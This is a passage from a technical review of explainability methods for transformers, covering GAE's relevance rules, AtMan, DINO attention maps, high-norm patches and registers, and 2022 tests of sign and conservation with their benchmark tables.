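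Some heads also linked regions to the phrases that describe them. In the best head for animals, the maximum attention weight from a region to its own phrase averaged 0.285, compared with 0.139 for a random phrase. But when Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights of all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region belonged together, it was right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single weight is therefore poor evidence that the model has matched a word with an object, even though the pattern holds on average.

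### Four relevance matrices

GAE runs one forward pass, then one backward pass from the score of the chosen answer to get a gradient for every attention weight. It then goes through the attention layers in the order the model ran them and updates up to four matrices. In these matrices, each row corresponds to the token that receives information and each column to an input token.

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Starting values |
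|---|---|---|---|
| R_tt | Words | Words | Identity matrix |
| R_ii | Regions | Regions | Identity matrix |
| R_ti | Words | Regions | Zeros |
| R_it | Regions | Words | Zeros |

The starting values describe the input before any attention takes place. Each token contains only itself, and neither modality contains anything from the other.

For every attention layer, GAE combines the heads into one matrix:

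Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

This formula is the same as Transformer attribution's, except that it uses the attention weights A instead of their LRP relevance. It also sets negative products to zero, which removes evidence against the answer. Tests from 2022 onwards found sign errors in GAE's maps for LXMERT.

When the words run self-attention, two matrices change:

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_tt

R_ti ← R_ti + Ā R_ti

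The first rule multiplies the relevance map by I + Ā, so a model with only self-attention gets the same kind of product over layers as in Transformer attribution. The second rule adds to each token's image relevance a weighted sum of the image relevance that the words already have, with weights from Ā. If the word "dog" has relevance of (0.6, 0.1) for two regions, and the CLS token's entry for "dog" in Ā is 0.5, the CLS token gains (0.3, 0.05). The rule therefore includes the image's indirect influence on the CLS token through the words, which the last co-attention matrix misses.

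When the words read from the image through co-attention, the rules are:

R_ti ← R_ti + N_ttᵀ Ā N_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it

Here N_tt and N_ii are normalised versions of R_tt and R_ii. GAE computes each by subtracting the identity matrix, dividing each row by its sum, and adding the identity matrix back. Multiplying attention by gradients usually makes the entries of Ā small, so without normalisation the 1s on the diagonal would outweigh the contributions from self-attention. After normalisation, each token's own content and the content it took from other tokens both have a total weight of one.

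The rule for R_tt covers information that returns to the text through the image. A word may attend to an image region that earlier attended to another word, and R_it records that earlier step. The same rules apply with text and image swapped.

The way to read out a map depends on the model. VisualBERT has a single matrix over all tokens, and its CLS row contains scores for both words and regions. In LXMERT, the word scores are in the CLS row of R_tt and the region scores are in the CLS row of R_ti. DETR needs only three matrices because its encoder does not attend to its decoder. The matrix that relates queries to image features has one row per query, so every detected object has its own heatmap.

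### A small example

A small example has one text token and two image regions. The text self-attention value is 0.2, the image self-attention rows are (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 0.2), and the text token's co-attention to the regions is (0.4, 0.1). These values are all entries of Ā, so they already include the gradients.

| Step | Text | Region 1 row | Region 2 row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
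| After self-attention | 1.2 | 1.1, 0.3 | 0, 1.2 |
| Without the identity | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0.2 |
| Rows divided by their sums | 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| With the identity again | 2 | 1.25, 0.75 | 0, 2 |

The co-attention step then gives the relevance of the two regions to the text token:

2 × (0.4 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0, 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2) = 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1)

The text token's co-attention to the first region is four times its co-attention to the second, but GAE gives both regions the same score. The vector at the first region's position already contained information from the second region, so GAE counts part of the text token's attention to the first region towards the second.

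How much it counts depends heavily on the normalisation. With the matrices from the second row of the table, the result would be 1.2 × (0.44, 0.24) = (0.528, 0.288), and the first region would still score almost twice as high as the second. The normalisation also discards the size of the self-attention values. If all the image self-attention values were ten times smaller, the normalised matrix and the final scores would be unchanged, even though the regions had exchanged far less of what matters for the answer.

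The transposed text matrix is harder to justify. Transposing changes nothing when there is a single text token. When there are several, the CLS token's row collects the regions that a word attends to if that word's vector already contains information from the CLS token. But those regions affect the CLS token only if it later attends to those words, and the self-attention rule already accounts for this later attention.

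### Tests on visual question answering

Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT with 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They removed tokens from one modality at a time and left the other complete. In the negative test on images, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy with GAE's ranking even after losing more than 80 percent of its image tokens, which left about seven of the 36 regions.

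The researchers had to adapt the older methods to co-attention for comparison. Their versions of raw attention, Grad-CAM, partial LRP and Transformer attribution used only the last co-attention layer. Their version of rollout combined that layer with the rolled-out self-attention of both modalities. Chefer and colleagues give the areas for both models in the conference version of the paper. The table shows the gap between the negative and positive areas, and a larger gap is better.

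| Method | LXMERT, image | LXMERT, text | VisualBERT, image | VisualBERT, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.41 | −7.24 | 9.03 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Raw attention | 7.17 | 5.76 | 16.83 | 10.47 |
| Partial LRP | 8.08 | 20.93 | 16.20 | 9.66 |
| Transformer attribution | 8.71 | 26.56 | 18.80 | 15.77 |
| GAE | 12.14 | 27.09 | 18.50 | 21.13 |

The new rules should matter most for LXMERT's image regions, where the map comes from R_ti, and GAE leads there by 3.4 points. For LXMERT's words, GAE differs from Transformer attribution mainly in not using LRP, and the two score nearly the same. On VisualBERT's images, Transformer attribution scores slightly better because its positive area is better, at 49.39 against 49.90 for GAE. Chefer and colleagues do not report margins of error, so neither method is clearly better on those images.

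Raw attention does much better on images than its reputation suggests, coming within 1.7 points of GAE on VisualBERT. Rollout has a negative gap on LXMERT's words, which means that removing the words it scored lowest did more damage than removing the words it scored highest, so its ranking was worse than a random order.

The image tests have a limited range because they leave the question intact. Many questions have a likely answer that can be guessed without the picture, and Chefer and colleagues note that accuracy never reaches zero, even when every token of one modality is removed. With GAE's ranking, the positive area on LXMERT was 51.10 for regions and 21.61 for words. Some of the accuracy that remained after 80 percent of the regions were removed may therefore come from the question rather than from a few well-chosen regions. This does not invalidate the comparison between methods,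 since all of them explained the same model on the same samples.

The difference between 51.10 and 21.61 adds behavioural evidence for the claim by Cao and colleagues that such models depend more on text than on images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model without the question cannot know what to answer, however well it uses the image.

### Object outlines from DETR

For DETR, Chefer and colleagues turned the heatmaps into object outlines. They used a model that other researchers had trained only to predict classes and boxes. They ran it on the 5,000 validation images of MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. For every detection with a class probability above 50 percent, they split the heatmap into foreground and background with Otsu's method, which sets a threshold based on the distribution of the scores. They then compared the foreground with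 the annotated outline.

Average precision counts a mask as correct if its intersection over union with the outline reaches a threshold, and averages the result over a series of thresholds. Average recall measures how many of the annotated objects the masks recover.

| Method | Average precision | Medium objects | Large objects | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
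| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| GAE | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

GAE's average precision is almost twice that of the next method, mostly because of its results on large objects. Rollout fails almost completely, possibly because its rows tend to become alike as layers accumulate. If every encoder token has nearly the same row, every query gets nearly the same map, whichever object it detected.

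The absolute scores are low, even though they come from a relaxed test. Thresholds usually run from 0.5 to 0.95, but they start at 0.2 in the instructions for the researchers' code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *hila-chefer/transformer-mm-explainability*. Chefer and colleagues explain that they lowered the threshold because the heatmaps often have holes and a mask cannot be better than its box. With a stricter threshold, the older methods scored only slightly above chance and GAE two to three times above it. Chefer and colleagues also left out small objects because the boxes for them were too poor.

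The lower threshold helps all the methods, so it does not explain GAE's lead. But the test still measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A detector might need only the edges of an object to draw a box, and a faithful map would then leave the middle empty and score badly.

### Which rules matter

Chefer and colleagues also tested simpler versions of GAE. One omitted the normalisation. Another summed the co-attention matrices of all layers without multiplying them by the self-attention matrices. A third replaced the old matrix with each new one instead of adding the two.

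| Version | DETR, average precision | LXMERT, image gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAE | 13.1 | 12.14 |
| No normalisation | 11.7 | 11.89 |
| No self-attention in the co-attention rule | 11.5 | 11.61 |
| Replacing instead of adding | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Summing over the layers is essential, and the other two parts make only a modest difference. The version that only sums gradient-weighted co-attention across the layers reaches 11.5 on DETR, well above the 7.2 of Transformer attribution, which used only the last co-attention layer. Much of GAE's advantage on this model seems to come from using every layer. The researchers did not test a version of Transformer attribution that also summed over the layers, which would have been a stronger competitor.

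On LXMERT, the two simpler versions did slightly better than full GAE in the positive image test, with areas of 50.60 and 50.57 compared with 51.10. Chefer and colleagues point out that the detector has already removed overlapping regions. The highest-scoring region is usually the same in all three versions and is often enough for the answer. In DETR, neighbouring image features overlap much more in content, so how self-attention has mixed them matters more.

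### Dropping LRP

On a vision transformer, GAE differs from Transformer attribution only in leaving out LRP, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of LRP. This comparison was missing in December 2020. The researchers repeated the ImageNet perturbation tests on ViT-Base.

| Test | Transformer attribution | GAE |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, predicted class | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| Positive, true class | 16.04 | 16.72 |
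| Negative, predicted class | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| Negative, true class | 55.04 | 55.67 |

The version with LRP does slightly better on the positive test but slightly worse on the negative one. For the predicted class, the gap between the two tests is 37.13 with LRP and 37.29 without it. Adding LRP back into GAE on LXMERT left the positive image area at 51.10 and lowered the negative one from 63.24 to 62.41. GAE clearly outperformed the version with LRP on VisualBERT's words. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP is unnecessary and recommended leaving it out because it requires a special implementation of every layer, while GAE only has to record the attention weights and their gradients.

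The formulas may explain why so little changes. Under the general LRP rule, the relevance of an attention weight is the weight times a second factor, which depends on the value vectors and on the relevance from the layers above. GAE uses the weight without this factor. Both methods also use the gradient, which depends on the value vectors and the layers above too, so the second factor may mostly repeat information that the gradient already provides.

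The finding covers only LRP as used in this formula, so other forms of LRP may still be useful in transformers. Researchers returned to the subject in 2022 with different rules. The "LRP" column in the paper's ViT results can also mislead readers, because it contains the earlier paper's scores for partial LRP, not the much worse ones for full LRP.

### Memory and generated text

GAE's three test models choose an answer from a list or detect objects. Most later image-text models are far larger and generate text one token at a time. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) argued that gradient methods are impractical for such models because a backward pass requires the stored results of every layer. They measured the December 2020 method using more than twice the memory of a forward pass. Even with memory optimisations, it could not explain a 34-billion-parameter model on an 80-gigabyte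 graphics processor. They did not measure GAE, which also needs a backward pass.

AtMan uses only forward passes. It suppresses one input token by multiplying that token's attention scores by 0.1 in every head and layer, before the softmax, and then measures how much less likely the model's output becomes. When the text was "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the continuation was "fries", suppressing "burgers" had by far the largest effect. Because AtMan intervenes in the model and observes the result, it is more like a perturbation test than like rollout or GAE.

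Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 lowers the token's weight if the score is positive (3 becomes 0.3) but raises it if the score is negative (−3 becomes −0.3). Deiseroth and colleagues observed that outputs generally became less dependent on the chosen token, so the scores that most affect the output are presumably mostly positive.

Suppressing one image patch often changes nothing, because the neighbouring patches show the same object. The photograph with two dogs has the same problem. AtMan therefore also suppresses patches whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen patch's vector. This handles repeated evidence within an object, and possibly a second dog, but the map then partly reflects which patches the image encoder represents similarly.

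The main image test used MAGMA, a 6-billion-parameter model that completed the prompt "This is a picture of". Deiseroth and colleagues compared the maps with annotated object outlines in 27,871 photographs. AtMan reached a mean average precision of 65.5, compared with 60.5 for integrated gradients and 58.3 for Transformer attribution. The outlines covered 56 percent of the image on average, so a random map should score close to 56, only slightly below the two older methods. On text, the test was how well the maps highlighted the passage that contained the answer to a question, and AtMan scored 73.7 to Transformer attribution's 72.7. Both tests measure agreement with annotations, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness.

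AtMan saves memory but takes more time, because it needs one forward pass for each token it tests. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds, roughly ten times as long as Transformer attribution. The passes are independent, so several processors can run them in parallel.

### Later use with image-text models

GAE and Transformer attribution remained the standard for comparison for some time. Barkan (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, still counted both among the state-of-the-art methods for transformers. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, criticised GAE for adding the relevance from before and after an attention step with equal weight, although one may matter much more for a given token. Rollout has the same weakness because it gives each part a fixed half share. Huang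 and Zhang weight the two parts by the importance of the token's values, and report better results than existing methods in perturbation tests on question answering and image captioning. They tested the method on a model of their own design, built on the image-text encoder CLIP, so the result may not hold for other architectures.

Most researchers who worked with such models did not run tests of this kind. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of which take several types of input or generate output. The most common explanations were based on attention, often just the last layer's weights averaged over the heads. The review's list of evaluation methods has 47 entries under qualitative judgement, some of them for the same study, and 18 under faithfulness. The faithfulness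 count is too high, because it includes agreement with reference explanations, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

In 2026, *SteerSeg*, *Seeing Before Colliding* and *DEX-AR* still use rollout with image-text models, but none relies on it as a faithful explanation. When a model generates text, it predicts each token separately, and each prediction can have its own explanation. A single heatmap for the whole answer therefore has to combine many maps. AtMan does this by averaging the change in likelihood over all the answer's tokens.

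## Raw attention in self-supervised vision transformers, from April 2021

The strongest support for raw attention came a month after GAE, from vision transformers trained without labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that the last layer's attention in such networks outlines the objects in a photograph. Their maps didn't require gradients, relevance rules or a product over layers.

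### Training without labels

DINO trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. It takes several crops from each image. Two large crops, which usually cover more than half of the image, go through both networks, while the small crops go only through the student. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for a different crop. A crop of a dog's paw should therefore give the same output as a crop showing most of the image. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's.

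The output is a softmax over 65,536 numbers that have no assigned meaning. Both networks could meet the objective by giving the same output for every image, so DINO adjusts the teacher's output. It subtracts a running average to keep any single number from dominating, and it sharpens the softmax to keep the output from becoming uniform. DINO computes the output from the CLS token, as a supervised vision transformer does, but it trains without labels.

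### From attention weights to outlines

Caron and colleagues turned attention into a mask by adding patches, from highest weight to lowest, until they held 60 percent of the total weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the first two patches form the mask. The scores measure the masks' intersection over union with annotated objects in the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation dataset. The paper's appendix gives the same scores for a threshold of 80 percent, so it is unclear which threshold produced them.

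| Network | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, 16-pixel patches | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| ViT-Small, 8-pixel patches | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The supervised networks were only 5.3 and 1.9 points better than untrained ones. MoCo-v2 (46.3), SwAV (46.8) and BYOL (47.8), which also train without labels, scored slightly higher than DINO. The outlines therefore seem to come from training without labels in general. The small crops are not essential either, since DINO scored 45.1 without them.

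The published pictures are also sharper than most attention maps because they use larger images and 8-pixel patches, which give a grid of 60 by 60 cells. Different heads attend to different things, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes. Caron and colleagues show the best head of each network in their visual comparison with supervised training. Someone with a new, unannotated photograph would have to guess which head is best.

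### An outline without a decision

These maps show where the CLS token attends in the last layer. The network has no class scores, so the maps are class-agnostic and cannot explain a classification, although Caron and colleagues call the learned features class-specific.

A self-supervised vision transformer doesn't classify images until someone trains a classifier on the CLS token's final vector. If one classifier names the breed of a dog and another decides whether the same photograph was taken indoors, both use the same frozen network and therefore have the same attention map. That map may outline the dog perfectly but explain the second decision poorly, since that decision probably depends on the room.

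Better outlines also did not mean higher classification accuracy. With a linear classifier on top, DINO's ViT-Small classified 77.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.4 percent for BYOL's, which had better outlines. The supervised ViT-Small reached 79.8 percent with much worse outlines. Its low outline score doesn't show that its attention map is unfaithful, because supervised networks may rely on the background, as Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf found in 2022.

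The DINO scores measure how well attention masks match annotated objects, so they are evidence of plausibility. They do not show which patches determine the CLS vector. One could test this by masking patches in order of attention and measuring how far the vector moves.

### Bright patches in the background

DINO's clean maps turned out to be an exception. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a transformer's internal vectors, worked much worse with DINO's successor, DINOv2, than with DINO. This led Darcet, Oquab and colleagues to study DINOv2 in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). They found that its attention maps contained a few isolated bright patches, mostly in plain background.

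These patches had unusually long vectors at the network's output. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch vectors had a norm (length) between 0 and 100, but a separate group had far higher norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of patches exceeded it, which would be about six of the 256 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

The high-norm patches became distinct from the others around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. At the input, these patches closely resembled their four neighbours, so the network could discard their content while losing little information.

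Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the long vectors contain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A high-norm patch contains less information about its own place in the image but more about the image as a whole, though the difference is small on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks reuse uninformative patches to store and process global information. A heatmap still draws the attention at the patch's original position, which may show only sky. In this extreme case of token mixing, the map correctly shows which vector the CLS token attends to but is misleading about which part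 of the image matters.

The same bright patches occurred in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but also found high-norm patches in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's base model had higher norms than a much larger version, so model size alone does not cause the high norms.

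Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in DINOv2-L, a smaller model, attracted strong attention without having a high norm at the output. Where they measured the norm may explain this. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) observed that the highest norms in this model drop in the last layer, so they identified the outliers one layer earlier. The last layer calculates its attention from the previous layer's output, so a patch could have a high norm when it attracts attention and a lower one when Baxevanakis and colleagues measured it.

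### What registers changed

Darcet and colleagues retrained the networks with extra tokens called registers. Like the CLS token, a register starts from a learned vector and takes part in every layer, but the model discards it at the end. The high norms disappeared from the patches and, in DINOv2, appeared in the registers instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots. Darcet and colleagues used four, which increased the computation by less than 2 percent.

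The table shows how often LOST located an object correctly on PASCAL VOC 2007, and the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the same networks.

| Model | LOST | LOST, registers | ImageNet | ImageNet, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

Even with registers, DINOv2 stayed below the original DINO's 61.9 percent. LOST also works on keys or values, so these results are about the patch vectors rather than the attention maps. Darcet and colleagues provide pictures of the attention maps.

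LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which gave clean maps even without registers. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the matrix that produces the values filters out the unusual part of the long vectors. If so, a large attention weight on a patch with a long vector may add little to the CLS token, like the weight on BERT's separator token.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Jiang and colleagues looked for the parts of existing networks that create the high norms. In OpenCLIP's base model, the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, followed by strong attention from the CLS token. Fewer than ten neurons in that block were consistently very active on the affected patches.

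The researchers then took ten such "register neurons" from the layers up to that point, copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice, and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with randomly selected neurons did not have this effect, even with equally high activations, which is good evidence that the register neurons determine where the outliers appear.

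Jiang and colleagues also use this to create a "test-time register", an untrained token of zeros. They move the large activations to this token, which removes them from the image patches. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 percent. Completely switching off the neurons that produce these activations lowered it by about 20 percent. The network therefore needs the large activations, but not at any particular place in the image.

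In another experiment, writing a misleading word on an object caused CLIP, an image-text model, to misclassify the image as the written class in 50.5 percent of cases. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches containing the word, the figure fell to 7.5 percent, almost the same as the 7.6 percent measured after painting over the word. A bright patch in an attention map can thus mark a place whose content the network has lost.

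Jiang and colleagues also tested whether removing the outliers improves attention maps. They compared the CLS token's last-layer attention with object outlines in the 4,276 ImageNet photographs that Chefer, Gur and Wolf had used.

| Model and measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, mean intersection over union | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| DINOv2, pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
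| DINOv2, mean average precision | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP, mean intersection over union | 34.7 | – | 40.0 |
| OpenCLIP, pixel accuracy | 76.0 | – | 74.2 |
| OpenCLIP, mean average precision | 79.2 | – | 82.1 |

Trained registers made the maps look cleaner but lowered two of the three scores. The network with trained registers came from a separate training run, which may account for part of the difference. The test-time register clearly helped OpenCLIP but helped DINOv2 very little, so cleaner maps do not always give better outlines.

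Adding registers to a trained model and continuing to train it may not be enough to remove the outliers. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robot controller, the new registers had barely changed early in the further training, and the outliers remained. The attention maps followed objects and grippers only after more changes to the network.

### Why the network uses the background

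A trained network produces the outliers through these neurons, but this does not explain why training leads to them. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) attribute the outliers to what they call lazy aggregation. Most patches in a photograph show background, and a label for the whole image does not indicate where the object is. Because attention connects all patches, information about the object can spread into background patches, where the CLS token can collect it.

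One test measured how similar each patch's final vector was to the CLS token's, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object. It did for 42.7 percent of images with a supervised ViT and 68.4 percent with a convolutional network. Registers removed the high norms, but the ViT's figure was still 41.5 percent. The bias toward background patches was present from the start of training, long before the high norms appeared in DINOv2.

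Shi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by limiting attention to small windows. In a ViT-Small, this raised the share of images whose most similar patch was on the object from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. They then built the CLS token from a selection of patches instead, which raised the share for ViT from 42.7 to 55.1 percent and removed the high norms.

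They also masked patches in order of similarity. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, while removing the least similar ones reduced it sharply. Used as an attribution, this similarity would therefore rank the patches almost in reverse order of importance. But similarity is not an attention weight, and the two can differ. In DINO, attention outlines objects, yet the most similar patch was on the object in only about 45 percent of images. The experiment is therefore evidence about how information spreads through the network, not a perturbation test of attention maps. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the origin of the high norms an open question.

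### Consequences for methods built on attention

The effect on raw attention is measured for the last layer of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but the evidence for image-text models consists of examples. Jiang and colleagues found that outliers from the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B also produced bright spots in the language model's attention to the image. A test-time register removed them and left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2. In one example, when the model was asked about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned map showed it attending to the wrong person.

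The effect on rollout can only be inferred from the formula. Suppose every token in the upper layers gives half its attention to one high-norm patch. After the residual correction, each other token passes 0.25 of its weight to that patch, and the patch keeps 0.75 of its own. Starting from the CLS token, the patch's share is 0.25 after one layer, 0.375 after two and 0.44 after three, and it approaches 0.5. Starting from any other ordinary patch gives the same shares, so the rows become more alike.

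Below the layer where the high norm appears, rollout passes this share on to the patches that the high-norm patch attended to. This is useful if the patch collected information for the CLS token. But rollout ignores value vectors, so it still assigns the patch up to half of the total when the patch's value vector is close to zero, as may happen in OpenCLIP. Outliers might also contribute to rollout's poor localisation in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

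Methods that multiply attention by its gradient should be less affected when a patch's value vector is small, because the gradient is then usually small too. But if the patch holds information that the classifier uses, the gradient can be large, and the map may highlight empty background as evidence for the class. This is also an inference.

A raw attention map leaves out attention to registers, because registers have no position in the image. If the CLS token gives 60 percent of its attention to a register, the map shows only the other 40 percent. Registers make the map clearer, but the network may still depend on global information in them, and the map does not show which patches that information came from.

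## Tests of sign and conservation, and repaired rules, from 2022

The perturbation tests of 2020 and 2021 removed many tokens at a time, so they measured the quality of a heatmap's ranking as a whole. They did not show whether a high-scoring token supports the answer, or whether the scores add up to the output they are meant to explain. Two papers at the same 2022 conference examined these properties, one the sign of the scores and the other their total.

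### Does the highest-scoring token support the answer?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the token with the largest score in absolute value, removed it, and measured the change in the network's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = confidence with the token − confidence without it

A region's score should have the same sign as its ΔC. If the signs differ, the explanation counts as a violation. Suppose a heatmap gives its highest score to a region showing a plate, and removing that region raises the confidence in "donut" from 0.6 to 0.7. Then ΔC is −0.1, so the region scored as the main support for the answer was evidence against it.

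Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks. They used two transformers, LXMERT and VisualBERT, both for answering questions about images. The simpler models either had one attention mechanism on top of a recurrent or convolutional network or were older visual question answering models. The table gives the average share of violations.

| Method | Simpler models | LXMERT and VisualBERT |
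|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Rollout | – | 0.434 |
| Partial LRP | – | 0.461 |
| Transformer attribution | – | 0.265 |
| GAE | – | 0.212 |

On the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. GAE had the fewest violations, but in about one case in five, the token it scored highest lowered the model's confidence. GAE sets negative products to zero, so its map cannot mark such a token as evidence against the answer.

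Every method that appears in both columns did worse on the transformers. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was the cause. To test this, they added non-linear layers to the simpler models, and the violation ratio rose for almost all methods.

They also took the product of attention and gradient apart, keeping either only the gradient's sign or only its magnitude.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
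|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × magnitude of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must identify the direction of a token's effect. But the magnitude alone helped slightly more than the sign alone on all three datasets, even though it produces only positive scores. A likely reason is that removing an unimportant token shifts the confidence only slightly, in a direction that is close to random, so choosing a token that clearly matters avoids many violations. The ratio therefore measures both whether a method finds an influential token and whether it gets the direction right.

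The 0.06 for VQA 2.0 should not be taken as the error rate for transformers, because Liu and colleagues do not name the networks it came from, and it is far below the 0.287 that the same product averaged on LXMERT and VisualBERT.

### How the usual measures hid the errors

Liu and colleagues sorted samples by how often they violated the test and compared their scores on four established measures of faithfulness. The scores hardly differed between samples that never violated the test and samples that always did.

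These measures mostly remove or keep many tokens together, such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The tokens just below the top-ranked one usually have the effect their scores indicate, which hides the error in its score. If the first region lowers the confidence by 0.05 and each of the next three raises it by 0.1, removing all four lowers it by about 0.25, so the ranking appears correct. One of the four measures, a rank correlation, also uses absolute values and so discards the sign. The perturbation tests on ViT-Base can hide the same error in the top score, because their first step masks a tenth of the pixels, about 20 patches.

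The two tests can even rank methods in opposite orders. On the transformers, raw attention had a lower, and so better, area than one-layer attention × gradient in a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens first (0.477 against 0.538), but it had far more violations. These results are compatible because the violation test checks only one token per input, so a map can pass it and be arbitrary everywhere else.

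### How LayerNorm makes relevance disappear

In the first table, Gradient × Input did well on the simpler models but slightly worse than random scores on the transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, which Wolf co-wrote, traced its failure in transformers to two components, LayerNorm and the attention head. They checked each component for conservation, which means that the Gradient × Input scores at its input should add up to the same total as those at its output.

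Ali and colleagues work through the chain rule, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The sum of all Gradient × Input scores is the rate at which the output changes when every input grows by the same percentage. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector x and divides by √(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x is multiplied by a factor t, the result is

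y(t) = t(x − mean) / √(ε + t²Var)

Without ε, the factor t cancels and y does not change at all, so the total relevance at the input is zero. With ε, differentiating at t = 1 gives

total relevance of x = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) × total relevance of y

For a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001. Only a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through.

A vector with two entries shows the extreme case. Ignoring ε, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), since the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. It does the same to every pair with a larger first entry, so a small change in either entry has no effect and both gradients are zero. If the score is 2y₁ − y₂, where y is the LayerNorm output, it equals 3, but Gradient × Input assigns none of it to the inputs.

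In longer vectors, individual entries can keep large scores, but the positive and negative scores almost cancel. Residual connections carry some relevance past the LayerNorm inside each block, but a vision transformer has one more LayerNorm between its last block and the classifier, and no residual connection bypasses it.

### How attention changes the total

In an attention head, a token affects the output in two ways. Its value vector enters the weighted sum, and its query and key help to determine the weights. If all inputs grow by a factor t, the values grow by t but the match scores grow by t², because each is a product of a query and a key. Larger scores make the softmax more extreme, which moves the output further. Ali and colleagues obtain

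total relevance of the inputs = total relevance of the outputs + 2 × Σ Cov(match scores, inputs) · gradient

The sum runs over the output tokens, and Cov is the covariance under each token's attention weights. This covariance measures whether the inputs that match well are also large in the direction that matters for the output.

If two tokens have values of 4 and 0 and match scores of 1.1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. The covariance between scores and values is 0.75 × 0.25 × 1.1 × 4 = 0.825. If the output's relevance is also 3, the inputs receive that plus twice the covariance, or 3 + 1.65 = 4.65. In another head the covariance may be negative, which would reduce the total. Some heads therefore count for too much in the finished map and others for too little.

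### Treating the weights as constants

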